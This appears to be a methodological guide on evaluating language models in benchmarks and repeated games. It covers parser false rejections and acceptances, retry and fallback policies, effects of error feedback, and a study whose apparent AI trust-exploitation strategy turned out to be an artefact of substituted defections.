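| Attempted | 1,000 | 980 |
| Valid at first attempt | 970 | 700 |
| Valid after retry | 20 | 130 |
| Substituted by the harness | 8 | 100 |
| Excluded | 2 | 50 |
| Analysed | 998 | 930 |

The four rows from "valid at first attempt" to "excluded" should add up to the number attempted. The difference between planned and attempted is the number of decisions that never arose, here because some runs with the long prompt crashed early. The decisions counted as "analysed" must be the ones the estimand covers. This study included fallback actions in its analysis, but an analysis of valid actions only would have used 990 and 830 decisions.

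A reader can calculate from these counts that 3 percent of decisions failed at the first attempt with the short prompt and about 29 percent with the long one. The harness, not the model, chose 0.8 percent of the analysed actions in one condition and almost 11 percent in the other. If a paper reported only the number of actions analysed, readers would see two samples of similar size and miss both differences.

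In repeated games and simulations, the table should also give the number of runs with at least one substituted action, because a substitution can affect the later moves in its run. A hundred substitutions might all fall in three broken runs, which a researcher can examine individually, or they might be spread across a hundred runs.

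## Check the parser against the raw text

A table of failures depends on the parser as well as the model. The parser may reject a reply that clearly states a choice, or record a choice the model never made. Researchers can find these errors only by reading some of the raw text.

### False rejections and false acceptances

A false rejection occurs when a reply contains a usable answer but the parser extracts none. A false acceptance occurs when the parser extracts something the model did not give as its answer. The invented replies below come from a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the prisoner's dilemma, and a game in which a player offers someone a share of 10 coins.

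| Reply | Parser's rule | Recorded | Model's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My move: cooperate" | Line must begin with "Move:" | Nothing | Cooperate | False rejection |
| "I won't defect. I'll cooperate." | First move named | Defect | Cooperate | False acceptance |
| "If I defect now, B will probably" | First move named | Defect | None (token limit) | False acceptance |
| "Out of 10 coins, I offer 4." | First number | 10 | 4 | False acceptance |
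| "I offer 4 and keep 6." | Last number | 6 | 4 | False acceptance |
| "A quick check rules out C, so D." | First capital from A to D | A | D | False acceptance |

False rejections appear in the failure count, but false acceptances look like any other answer in the data and trigger no retry. A researcher who loosens a parser to reduce failures can therefore make the data worse. For example, a parser that takes the first number it finds will almost never report a failure, even when that number is not the model's answer.

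Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found a parser error in published code for scoring MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems in English and ten other languages. The code, on the data-science site Kaggle, takes the last number after the word for "answer", treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops any zeros at the end of the decimals. In French, a full stop can separate thousands, so the code turns "2.000", meaning two thousand, into 2.

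GPT-5 initially scored 97.6 percent on a maths test in English and 80.0 percent in French. Adapting the code to French number formats raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions raised it by another 8.4. After similar corrections to the English test, the gap fell from 17.6 points to 1.2. Anyone relying on the initial scores would have concluded that GPT-5 was much worse at maths in French.

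### How unevenly parsers fail

The same parser can work almost perfectly for one model and fail on nearly every reply from another. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models with downloadable weights on 15 sets of questions, asking them to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by their answer. They then used a regular expression, or regex (a search pattern for text), to look for those words.

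The researchers compared the regex scores with the verdicts of a language model that saw each reply beside the correct answer. Eleven people independently made 3,212 judgements on a sample of the replies and matched the model's verdict 97.5 percent of the time.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the regex found no answer in 97.6 percent of replies from the smallest SmolLM model and 0.0 percent of those from Phi-4 14B. The failure rate also varied by test. For Llama-3 70B, it was 0.9 percent on MMLU, 25.4 percent on grade-school maths and 92.1 percent on MATH, a harder set of problems. For the much smaller Llama-3 8B, it was only 18.5 percent on MATH, so a larger model's replies are not always easier to parse.

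The parser caused most of Llama-3 70B's recorded failures on MATH. The model scored 73.1 points lower with regex scoring than with a language-model judge, and 71.5 of those points came from replies in which the regex found no match.

Other parsing failures may have occurred because the reply contained no answer. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, the regex found no answer in half of Apertus 8B's replies, and the judge found no correct answers among those replies. Some may have reached the study's 2,048-token limit before giving an answer. Others may have contained a readable wrong answer, in which case missing it would still be a false rejection, though it did not affect the score.

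A low failure rate can be just as misleading. The regex extracted an answer from all but 0.1 percent of Qwen-3 32B's replies on MMLU, yet regex scoring still lowered the model's score by 27.9 points. The scoring code required an exact match with the correct letter, so it probably rejected answers with extra text, such as "C) Paris" instead of "C". A poker harness could likewise extract "raise to 40" and then reject it as an unknown action.

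Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained a small model to mark answers. When they used it only on replies where the regex had found nothing, agreement with the language-model verdicts on multiple-choice tests rose from 88.8 to 90.5 percent. When they used it on every reply, agreement reached 97.7 percent. Most of the errors were therefore in replies where the regex had extracted something, and a researcher who read only the replies where it found nothing would have missed them.

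### Rankings that change with the scoring

A parser that misreads one model's answers more often than another's can change which model appears better. *EuroLLM-22B* compares a parser with a human reader on three models and four tests, using 100 questions from each test. The table shows two of the models. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K contains grade-school maths questions.

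| Test | Gemma-3-27B, regex | Gemma-3-27B, human | Qwen-3-32B, regex | Qwen-3-32B, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80 | 80 | 79 | 85 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59 | 59 | 59 | 73 |
| GPQA | 46 | 46 | 54 | 62 |
| GSM8K | 82 | 93 | 59 | 90 |

On MMLU, Gemma leads Qwen under regex scoring but trails it under human marking. The regex lead is a single question, so this reversal alone is weak evidence. The changes on the other benchmarks are more worrying, because human marking turns a tie on MMLU-Pro into a 14-point lead for Qwen and cuts Gemma's lead on GSM8K from 23 points to 3. The report attributes the MMLU reversal largely to Gemma following formatting conventions more closely.

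Changing the scoring rule moved one model from last place to joint first in Pall (2026), *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*. Pall asked twelve models 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and scored the same answers under different rules. Under strict text matching, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last with 75.12 percent (101 failures). When Pall also accepted answers that a judge model from an unrelated family approved, the DeepSeek model's score rose to 98.0 percent (8 failures).

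This is weak evidence that the DeepSeek model is joint best. Another language model, not a person, reviewed the answers. The combined rule can only add credit, so it can raise scores most for models with many strict failures. When Pall used the judge's verdicts alone, no model scored above 94.83 percent. At least 13 of the DeepSeek model's answers must therefore have passed the text match but failed the judge's review. Someone would have to read those answers to find out whether the text match wrongly accepted them or the judge wrongly rejected them.

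The strict scorer rejects some correct answers. A second person answered 44 of the numerical questions, and the scorer marked 8 of those answers as disagreeing with the reference. Pall reviewed all 8 and found that they gave the same values or conclusions as the reference and differed only in details such as currency symbols, date formats and the amount of working shown.

After Pall accounted for the task and the model, reply length did not predict which strict failures the judge would reverse. Token limits ranged from 200 to 2,048 across models, so truncation may explain part of the difference.

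### Read a sample from every condition

An overall success rate can hide these problems. The arithmetic study by Srivastava and colleagues reports a 98.7 percent extraction rate, based on a hand-checked sample of 500 replies. This is good evidence that the parser usually works, but if the sample was spread evenly across the 53 models, it contained only nine or ten replies from each.

If a parser fails on 10 percent of a model's output, a check of nine replies has a 39 percent chance of finding no failures. A success rate of 98.7 percent implies six or seven failures in the sample. If they all came from one model, the parser failed on about two-thirds of that model's sampled replies. The overall rate also does not separate false acceptances from other errors.

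A better check measures both kinds of error in each condition:

1. Fix the parser version and run it on the stored raw text.
2. In each condition, draw one random sample from the accepted replies and another from the rejected replies. If there are few rejected replies, take them all.
3. Remove the condition, the model's name and the parser's verdict, then shuffle the replies together.
4. Ask two people to write down the action each reply names, with "none" and "unclear" as permitted answers. Have them settle disagreements before anyone reveals the conditions.
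5. Compare their labels with the parser's output and estimate both error rates for each condition.

Two readers are better than one because people also misread replies. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined 80 disagreements between their human readers and the language-model judge. They attributed 19 percent to human reading errors and 17 percent to errors by the model. In a third of the cases, the answer was ambiguous, and "unclear" is the right label for such answers.

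The invented results below come from two conditions with 1,000 replies each.

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the parser | 970 | 700 |
| Accepted replies read | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong action recorded | 1 | 8 |
| Rejected by the parser | 30 | 300 |
| Rejected replies read | 30 | 100 |
| Usable answer found | 24 | 20 |
| Estimated false acceptances, all replies | 1.0% | 5.6% |
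| Estimated false rejections, all replies | 2.4% | 6.0% |

Each estimate is the error rate in a sample multiplied by the number of replies that sample represents, then divided by the 1,000 replies in the condition. For the long prompt, 8 percent of 700 accepted replies is 56 false acceptances, or 5.6 percent of the total.

Together, the two kinds of error affect 3.4 percent of replies to the short prompt and 11.6 percent of replies to the long one. A better parser would recover most of the rejected replies to the short prompt, since 24 of the 30 rejections were parser errors. It would help much less with the long prompt, where about 80 percent of the rejected replies contained no usable answer.

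A parser that tends to record "defect" by mistake will lower the measured cooperation rate, even if it makes the same number of errors in both conditions. Researchers should count errors separately for each recorded action.

If readers find no errors in a sample of 100 accepted replies, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent, which matters in a close comparison. After repairing a parser, researchers should rerun it on every condition and check it on a new sample, because they designed the repair around the errors in the old one.

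### Guessing when extraction fails

Some scoring code guesses when it finds no answer in a reply. The standard code for MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, picks an option at random. A random guess among k options has a 1/k chance of being right, so if the code finds no answer in a share f of replies, guessing adds about f/k to the accuracy the model would get if those replies counted as wrong.

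Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found no readable answer in 47.4 percent of Llama-3 3B's replies on MMLU-Pro. Replacing each of these with a random guess among ten options would add about 4.7 points to the model's score. It would add nothing to the score of Qwen-3 0.6B, which had a failure rate of 0.0 percent. On a test with four options, guessing for 47.4 percent of the replies would add almost 12 points.

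Replacing rejected answers with random guesses is a poor remedy for false rejections. If 60 percent of the rejected answers were correct, guessing among ten options would mark only about 10 percent of the rejected answers as correct. When a reply contains no answer, a correct guess gives the model credit for an answer it never gave. Guessing also leaves no blanks in the results, so the failures are easy to overlook.

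Some benchmarks have a rule that replaces unparseable output with a random guess. In an agent study, that guess is a random action, and it distorts averages as any other fallback action does. A study that has to follow such a rule should also publish the parser failure rate and the score without guesses.

### Use a second model as the extractor

A second language model can recover answers that a fixed pattern (regex) misses, such as a choice stated in the middle of a sentence. In the *EuroLLM-22B* comparison, the average score from three judge models was within 2 points of the human score for every evaluated model on every test. The regex score differed from the human score by as much as 35 points.

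Those judges had an easier task than an extractor in most agent studies, because a game usually has no correct move to compare a reply with. The extractor has to identify which move the player chose, if any.

An extractor can also invent an answer. Suppose a reply reaches its token limit after "B has defected twice, so the obvious response is". The extractor may complete the sentence and report "defect". If it also has the question, it may report its own answer. In the *EuroLLM-22B* comparison, the judges gave Gemma an average of 61 on MMLU-Pro and the human gave it 59. The judges therefore accepted some answers that the human rejected, but this doesn't show that they invented any.

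The extractor is less likely to invent an answer if researchers give it only the reply and the list of legal actions, with "no answer" as an option. They can also require it to quote the words that state the choice, and have the harness check that the quotation appears in the reply. This check catches answers with no basis in the text, but the extractor may still misinterpret the words it quotes.

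Withholding the question from the marker may make little difference when answers are short. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their small marking model without the questions, its agreement with the language-model verdicts fell by 0.4 points on multiple-choice tests and stayed the same on maths. It fell by 5 points on questions about a passage, where the wording of the question matters more. They still gave the model the correct answer, so these figures are only a rough guide for agent studies.

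The extractor needs the same validation as any other parser, with separate error rates for each condition. The small marking model agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts on GPQA on average, but with only 77.7 percent for OLMo-3 32B. For Ministral-3 3B on AIME 2025, it agreed with 56.7 percent, compared with 80.0 percent for the regex. A model without special training can do even worse. Qwen-3 0.6B agreed with only 50.2 percent of the verdicts on MMLU, about chance for a true-or-false judgement, while Qwen-3 14B reached 98.6 percent.

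To test whether the parser invents actions, researchers can cut complete replies off before they state a choice and count how often the parser still returns an action. It should return "no answer" every time.

The extractor should read every reply, including those the original parser accepted. If it reads only the rejected ones, it gives the models with the most formatting errors a second chance and misses the replies the parser wrongly accepted. Where the parser and the extractor disagree, a person who does not know which experimental condition the reply came from should read it.

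## Check what retries do to the data

A harness that retries failed replies can produce a complete set of choices from a model that often fails. These choices may differ from those the model would have made if every reply had been valid. The size of the difference depends on what triggers a retry and whether the harness changes the prompt when it retries.

### Retries with an unchanged prompt

Suppose the harness sends the same prompt until it gets a valid reply, and each reply is an independent random draw. Statisticians call this rejection sampling, because it discards every draw that fails a test and keeps the first that passes. If the model chooses action a with probability p(a), and a reply that chooses a is valid with probability v(a), then:

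accepted share of a = p(a) × v(a) ÷ (the sum of p × v over all actions)

Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma chooses to cooperate half the time and defect half the time. Its replies are valid 95 percent of the time when it cooperates but only 60 percent when it defects, perhaps because it reasons for longer before defecting and hits the token limit more often. On average, 1,000 first attempts would produce 475 valid cooperations, 300 valid defections and 225 failures. Cooperation would then make up 61.3 percent of the 775 valid replies.

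Retrying the 225 failures does not correct this. The second attempts produce about 107 cooperations, 68 defections and 51 more failures, so cooperation again makes up 61.3 percent of the valid replies. After further retries, the harness has 1,000 valid choices and no failures, but the expected shares are the same as if the researcher had excluded the failures, and the extra data only narrow the margin of error.

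If a second prompt made both kinds of reply equally likely to be valid, the harness would record 50 percent cooperation for it. The researcher would see an 11-point gap between the prompts and no missing data in either.

Retrying failed replies and excluding them give the same expected results only when all the replies are drawn from the same prompt. Suppose half the rounds are easy, with 90 percent cooperation and no failures, and half are hard, with 50 percent cooperation and a 50 percent failure rate that does not depend on the choice. The true cooperation rate is 70 percent. Excluding failures gives 76.7 percent because it discards half of the hard rounds. Retrying until each reply is valid keeps every round and gives 70 percent. Retries can therefore keep hard rounds in the data, but if some choices are more likely than others to make a reply invalid, those choices will still be underrepresented.

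For two actions, the formula means that the odds of one against the other among accepted replies are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of their validity rates. In the first example, the true odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 95/60, so the accepted odds are about 1.58 to 1, and the action with the higher validity rate makes up about 61.3 percent of accepted replies.

This helps judge whether retries could explain a published result. In the poker study, Rong and colleagues also retry replies with an invalid amount. Raises probably have more ways to fail than folds, because a raise needs a sensible amount and a fold needs only a zero. When each model played against copies of itself, Participation ranged from about 18 percent for the most cautious model to about 45 percent for GPT-5.4. If each hand were a single decision, producing that gap through retries alone would require one model's replies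 to be about a quarter as likely to be valid when it entered a hand as when it folded, which seems unlikely. But three of the models fell between about 18 and 23 percent, and a ratio of about three-quarters would be enough to produce that smaller gap.

### Retry limits and repeated failures

Most harnesses stop retrying at some point, and many then substitute a fallback action, so their data contain both accepted choices and fallback actions. The table continues the example in which the player's true cooperation rate is 50 percent.

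| Maximum attempts | Decisions still invalid | Cooperation with a "defect" fallback | Cooperation with a "cooperate" fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 58.2% | 63.3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| No limit | 0% | 61.3% | 61.3% |

More attempts make the choice of fallback less important, but both columns approach 61.3 percent, not 50. With a "defect" fallback, not retrying gives the most accurate figure, but only because 200 of the 225 failed replies in this example happened to be defections. A researcher who saw only the final data could not know that.

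These calculations assume independent draws. With greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same failed reply each time. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that used simulated office tools to complete 24 tasks. In one version, the harness deleted each failed call before prompting the model again, and 80 percent of failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the failed call and its error message stayed in the prompt, the share was 31 percent.

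Random sampling brings back some variety, but failures can still cluster in particular situations. In one hand of the poker study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 held a three and a five and needed 55 retries before it produced a valid fold, an unsurprising choice with such a weak hand. Rong and colleagues describe the failed replies as empty JSON. Even if nine in ten replies to that prompt were invalid, 55 independent attempts would all fail only about 0.3 percent of the time. Either valid replies were extremely rare in that situation or the attempts were not independent.

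### Retries with an error message

Many harnesses add an error message to the prompt before retrying, and this change in the prompt may change the model's choice. This matters most when replies fail more often in one condition than in another. If 30 percent of decisions in one condition follow an error message and only 1 percent do in the other, a difference in results could come from the error messages as well as from the two prompts the study set out to compare.

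Gumaan measured how a record of failure changes a model's next action. The measure, called corrective gain, compares the probability of the failed action before and after the harness adds that action and its error message to the prompt:

corrective gain = log P(failed action, before) − log P(failed action, after)

The gain is positive if the record made the model less likely to repeat its mistake, which is what the harness is supposed to achieve, and negative if the record made a repeat more likely.

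The tool-call study tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, all very small by current standards. Gumaan took correct calls and introduced typical mistakes, such as a missing argument or a badly written date. The average gain was negative for every model. It was about −1.03 nats per token (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm), so the record multiplied the probability of each token in the failed call by about 2.8 on average. A second test, in which three of the models repaired short programs, gave a similar result.

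Under greedy decoding, the models never produced the failed call before the record and produced it in an average of 19 percent of cases afterwards. The rate varied widely by model. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the call in 27 to 43 percent of cases, Qwen2.5-0.5B did so in 3 percent, and the other two never did.

Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the prompt, not from the content of the error message. Shortening the message or adding a hint about the correct call made no clear difference. Quoting the failed call a second time made the model more likely to repeat it, and replacing the call with a description of the error removed about three-quarters of the effect.

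*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) extended the test to eight models of similar size playing Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Connect Four and Othello. The average gain was −1.38 nats per token, but this result was less consistent. Four models had a clearly negative gain, three had unclear results, and Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat a failed move. Qwen3-0.6B had a gain of −5.45, and the simple average of the other seven is about −0.67. The effect was clear for illegal moves but not for legal but losing moves.

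The games study also gives reason to doubt that the negative gain applies to ordinary retries. Most of the failed moves in the main test came from altering a correct move, and the model would seldom have played them. When Gumaan instead used failing moves that the model ranked among its top three, the gain was +1.34. Greedy decoding chose these moves in 66 percent of cases before the failure record and 32 percent afterwards. This second result is the better guide to real retries, which follow mistakes the model has made. An error message probably discourages a model from repeating its mistake, though these models still did so about a third of the time.

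The more worrying finding for a study of behaviour is that, after the record, the probability of the failed move depended very little on how likely the model had been to play it before. A choice made after an error message may therefore reveal less about the model's original inclination than a first attempt does. Gumaan had not originally planned this analysis, and it covers only the failed move, so the finding needs a separate test.

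These numbers shouldn't be used to correct results from large models, because the larger model in each family had the milder effect in the tool-call study, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating beyond the sizes tested. The studies do show that error feedback can change the next action, and that the direction of the change depends on the model and the mistake.

Small changes in wording can also affect performance. In the 24 office tasks, a standing instruction not to repeat failed calls did not clearly reduce repetition, but the number of solved tasks rose from 10 to 14. The sample is small, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation. An earlier version of the experiment showed the required format as a short dialogue, and the models copied the label "you:" into their replies. The parser rejected those replies, and the rejection rate differed between the harnesses being compared, so Gumaan had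 to repeat the whole run. Retry prompts could cause the same problem, since they often include an example of the correct format.

A harness can change the next prompt without retrying, as the error notices do in *GPTNT*, the bomb-defusal game. In one mode, the bomb's clock also advances three seconds with every turn of the player who handles the bomb, so the next decision comes with both a warning and less time left.

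### Retries after a wrong answer

Retrying after an unreadable reply lets the model restate its choice or make one that the harness can read, but retrying after a wrong answer gives it another chance to succeed. If a model solves a task 40 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, allowing up to two more attempts after a wrong answer raises its score to 78.4 percent (1 − 0.6³). Retrying only unreadable replies would leave the score at 40 percent, provided that readable and unreadable attempts are equally likely to be correct.

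Extra attempts are legitimate if users will have them too, for example when a coding agent can run its tests and try again. A study that allows three attempts should then describe the score as success within three attempts and give every system the same number of attempts.

Illegal moves fall between these cases. Asking again after an illegal chess move removes one wrong option and gives the player another chance to find a good move. If the study measures chess skill, the retry makes the player look better than it is. The harness in Gumaan's games study goes further. It restores the position after some losing moves and lets the player choose again. That suits a study of how players respond to failure, but it would inflate a win rate.

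Retrying after an empty answer or a timeout can favour some systems, even though the trigger ignores correctness, because systems differ in how they fail. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asks agents 581 questions about three collections of personal files, more than 2,000 files in all. In a test like this, the agent may need to combine evidence from several documents, so difficult questions will probably cause more timeouts and empty answers.

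Suppose two agents in such a test each answer half of the questions correctly. On the other half, the first agent returns nothing and the second guesses wrongly. Either agent would solve 30 percent of its missed questions on a second attempt, but the harness retries only empty answers, and only once. The first agent's score rises to 65 percent, while the second's stays at 50. The entire gap comes from the retry rule, because only the first agent gets second attempts.

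Timeouts can have the same effect. If a study retries only the runs that time out, a slow agent gets second attempts that a fast agent with wrong answers does not. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by letting the fast agent retry a random sample of the questions it got wrong. If it often succeeds, the retry rule is giving the slow agent an advantage. The simplest remedy is to give both agents the same number of attempts at every question and score them the same way.

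### Retry policies in published studies

A retry can change a model's settings as well as its prompt. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), models try to discover a hidden category, such as "animal", by proposing sets of three items and learning whether each set fits. When a reply is not valid JSON or breaks the required format, the harness prompts the model again for strict JSON. To save time, it also lowers the effort setting of reasoning models from medium to low.

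*FALSIFYBENCH* mainly compares reasoning models with models that answer without extended reasoning. The reduction in effort applies only to the reasoning models, so a format error can change how they make their next move in a way that doesn't affect the other models. Less reasoning probably makes those moves worse, in which case the retries would make the reasoning models' advantage look smaller than it is. The size of the effect depends on how many accepted moves came from retries.

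| | Rong and colleagues | Bertolazzi and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Poker | Discovering a hidden category | Estimating a probability from reports |
| Trigger | Empty reply, missing or unknown action, invalid amount | Invalid JSON or wrong format | Network error, timeout or server error |
| Limit | 60 attempts | Three additional retries after the first failure | One repeat of the same input |
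| If failures continue | The program stops with an error | Did not happen | The failure counts against the model, with its own flag |
| Main risk | Selection among valid replies | A changed prompt and less reasoning | Timeouts caused by long replies |

A limit of 60 attempts per decision can hide almost any failure rate. A model that produced a valid reply only one time in ten would still complete 99.8 percent of its decisions, if its attempts were independent. Rong and colleagues published their logs, so other researchers can count the failures.

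In *FALSIFYBENCH*, all 12 models completed every game within the permitted retries. This shows that the harness worked, but not how often the models failed at first. Retries do not count toward the 20 turns in a game, so format errors carry no direct penalty, which is sensible if the study is about reasoning and not formatting.

Shao and colleagues' policy carries the least risk of selection because it never redraws a reply that the model completed. Its weak point is timeouts, which can result from a slow network or a model that writes for too long. If timeouts are much more common for one model or for longer prompts, researchers should not treat them all as infrastructure failures.

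### Compare the attempts

Researchers who retry failed replies should report three things for each condition. All of them come from the attempt records.

The first is the result from valid first attempts, shown beside the final result. If the two differ, retries changed the data, either because the prompt changed or because the retries brought difficult cases back in. Agreement doesn't rule out selection, because retrying with an unchanged prompt repeats the same selection. In the opening example, both figures are 61.3 percent although the true rate is 50 percent.

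The second is the number of attempts per decision. The average is useful, but a few decisions with dozens of retries can dominate it, so the study should also give the first-attempt failure rate and the largest number of attempts. A large difference in first-attempt failure rates between conditions is a warning even when both conditions end with complete data.

The third is the model's choices by attempt number. Suppose 225 of 1,000 first attempts fail, and the model cooperates in 61.3 percent of the valid ones. After a reminder about the format, 200 second attempts are valid, and the model cooperates in 160 of them, or 80 percent. Counting these attempts raises the overall cooperation rate to about 65 percent. The reminder may have encouraged cooperation, but the model may also have been more inclined to cooperate in the rounds where its first attempt failed.

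A small experiment can separate these explanations. When a first attempt fails, the harness randomly either repeats the original prompt or adds the reminder. The two groups then contain similar rounds, so a difference in their recorded choices is evidence that the reminder matters. The reminder may change the model's choice or change which choices arrive in a valid form. With 225 failures, each group would have only about 112 rounds, and the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 15 percentage points. Testing the reminder on a larger set of saved prompts, including those that produced a valid reply the first time, can give a more precise answer.

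## Trace substituted actions through games and simulations

A substituted action changes only one score in a test of separate questions, but in a repeated game like the one between players A and B, it can also change later moves.

### A player that mostly did not answer

In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) set out to measure how well models reason about other players. Seven models played 1,855 games of five kinds. One kind was a 15-round repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), in which players exchanged messages before each decision.

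Another was a bluffing game called Strategic Claim. In each of ten rounds, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any opposing claim that meets or exceeds it. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points. A caught bluffer loses 4 points to the challenger, and a player who challenges a truthful claim loses 2 points to the other player.

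Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, had the highest rating in the prisoner's dilemma, at 1,886 on a scale borrowed from chess. The next model reached 1,566. Only Kimi K2 Thinking seemed to respond to the payoffs, and the paper suggested that its step-by-step reasoning might be the cause.

Reasoning caused these results, but only by using up the token limit. The harness allowed 1,024 tokens per reply, including hidden reasoning, and Kimi often reached the limit before writing an answer. The parser recorded each empty reply as a defection, which accounts for 1,498 of Kimi's 1,920 decisions. In Strategic Claim, it recorded an empty reply as a claim of 1 with a challenge threshold of 5. These defaults make up 1,274 of Kimi's 1,280 decisions and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's 1,280. A claim of 1 can never be a bluff, so Kimi's recorded bluffing rate on low numbers was only 0.3 percent.

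The study's main statistic rewarded the substituted defections. It assumes that a player picks actions with probabilities that depend on their payoffs, U:

P(defect) = exp(λ × U(defect)) ÷ [exp(λ × U(defect)) + exp(λ × U(cooperate))]

A λ of zero means random play, and a higher λ means the player more reliably picks the action with the higher payoff. Defecting always has the higher payoff within a single round, so a model that mostly cooperates gets a λ of about zero, and one that mostly defects gets a positive value. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the payoff is 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so defecting 78 percent of the time gives a λ of about 0.63. A model that cooperated whenever it answered, but returned nothing 78 percent of the time, would get the same value. The paper reported 1.10 for Kimi and 0.01 for each of the other six models.

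The failures also produced a trend. The table covers all the prisoner's dilemma games, and its shares of empty replies are calculated from the decision counts in the revised paper.

| Rounds | Empty replies | Cooperation, as recorded | Cooperation, empty replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5.1% | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| 3–4 | 9.9% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| 5–6 | 12.6% | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| 7–8 | 14.5% | 79.5% | 93.0% |
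| 9–10 | 14.9% | 76.1% | 89.4% |
| 11–15 | 15.1% | 76.0% | 89.5% |

Recorded cooperation fell by almost 14 points from the first rounds to the last, but by only 5 points with the empty replies excluded. Kimi produced 1,498 of the 1,517 empty replies. More than nine in ten of its replies in the last five rounds were empty, probably because the growing history in each prompt gave it more to reason about. In the data file, Kimi's cooperation rate dropped from 77 percent to 5 percent, which looked like a strategy of winning opponents' trust and then exploiting it.

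### What the correction withdrew and what survived

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the fault themselves by checking whether each recorded action could be recovered from the text of the raw reply. Only 21.7 percent of Kimi's moves in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.5 percent of its moves in Strategic Claim passed this check. They retitled the revised paper *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* and released the transcripts with a validity flag for every move.

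The revision withdraws Kimi's rating, its λ of 1.10 and the claim that it timed its defections strategically. It also withdraws the first version's finding that, across all seven models, those that were good at judging a partner's confidence tended to be bad at bluffing, with a correlation of −0.95. Repairing the rating method changed the correlation to −0.81. Removing the results in which most moves were invalid left four models and a correlation of −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85, which is too wide to confirm or rule out the relationship.

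Substituted answers also affected a word game in which two players try to say the same word. The parser sometimes recorded "word" when a reply contained no answer. Players appeared to agree on "word" in 62 games, making it the second most common match.

The models that did answer cooperated in 85 to 99.5 percent of their prisoner's dilemma decisions, and that result still holds. The large differences in bluffing also hold. Among models with usable data, GPT-4o-mini bluffed least, on 11 percent of low numbers (1 to 3), and Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed most, on 73 percent. The explanation that strategic reasoning produced these results is less well supported, because a single fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new games at least as well as any of the game-theoretic models.

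The revision also corrects errors unrelated to the parser. The first version compared bluffing with an equilibrium rate of 34 percent, derived from payoffs that the harness never used. The correct rate for low numbers is 67 percent. A separate bug produced the claim that models stop bluffing when the prompt describes the game in formal or minimal language. The reworded games lacked a data field that the analysis code needed, so the code reported a bluffing rate of zero, even though almost every reply in those games was valid. After recomputing the rates, the researchers found no change in Claude Haiku's bluffing and an eightfold increase in GPT-4o-mini's.

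In rounds 9 and 10 of Strategic Claim, the models bluffed on 51.5 percent of low numbers when they answered, but the parser's defaults lowered the recorded rate to 34.4 percent, which happened to be almost exactly the incorrect equilibrium rate. The paper's first version reported a similar figure, which the authors could not reproduce, as evidence that the models had converged on equilibrium play.

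### Why deleting the row may not repair the run

In a hypothetical 15-round game between players A and B, A always copies B's previous move and B never forgives a defection.

1. In rounds one to five, both players cooperate.
2. In round six, the harness defects for A, whose reply was cut off, while B cooperates.
3. In round seven, B defects because it has seen A's recorded defection. A copies B's last move and cooperates.
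4. From round eight, A copies B's defection and B goes on defecting, so both defect until the end.

The players chose 29 of the 30 recorded moves, and 12 of the 30, or 40 percent, are cooperative. Deleting the substituted row raises the rate only to 41 percent (12 of 29), whereas without the failure it would have been 100 percent. The final scores don't reveal the failure either, because both players end with the same total, 28 points instead of 45.

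How far the damage spreads depends on B.

| B's response to a defection | Cooperation, as recorded | Substituted row deleted | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps cooperating | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies A's previous move | 66.7% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Never forgives | 40.0% | 41.4% | 100% |

Deleting the row for the substituted move removes its effect only if B ignored that move. With 1 of 30 moves invalid, the result could shift by at most about 3 points under the mixture formula, but the actual shift is as large as 60. If A had promised to cooperate in the message before round six, B would have seen a broken promise as well as a defection.

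This limits the corrected series in the prisoner's dilemma, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed empty replies but not the games that contained them. The series still includes the moves that Kimi's opponents made after seeing its substituted defections, so some of the remaining 5-point decline may be retaliation for moves that Kimi never chose. The first version of the paper lists cascades of defection after a single defection as a typical pattern in this game, and an empty reply may have started some of them. Late cooperation was 89.5 percent, so correcting for this effect could raise it by at most 10.5 points.

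A smaller weakness is that the series excludes empty replies but keeps truncated ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out of tokens partway through its reasoning, and the parser then took a move from the unfinished text. In this game, 22.6 percent of the model's moves fail the stricter check against the raw text.

Anyone with the released transcripts could settle most of this by looking only at games without Kimi. At least 272 of the 400 games qualify, and they contain at most 19 empty replies in total. If cooperation also declines by 5 points in those games, retaliation against actions substituted by the parser does not explain the decline.

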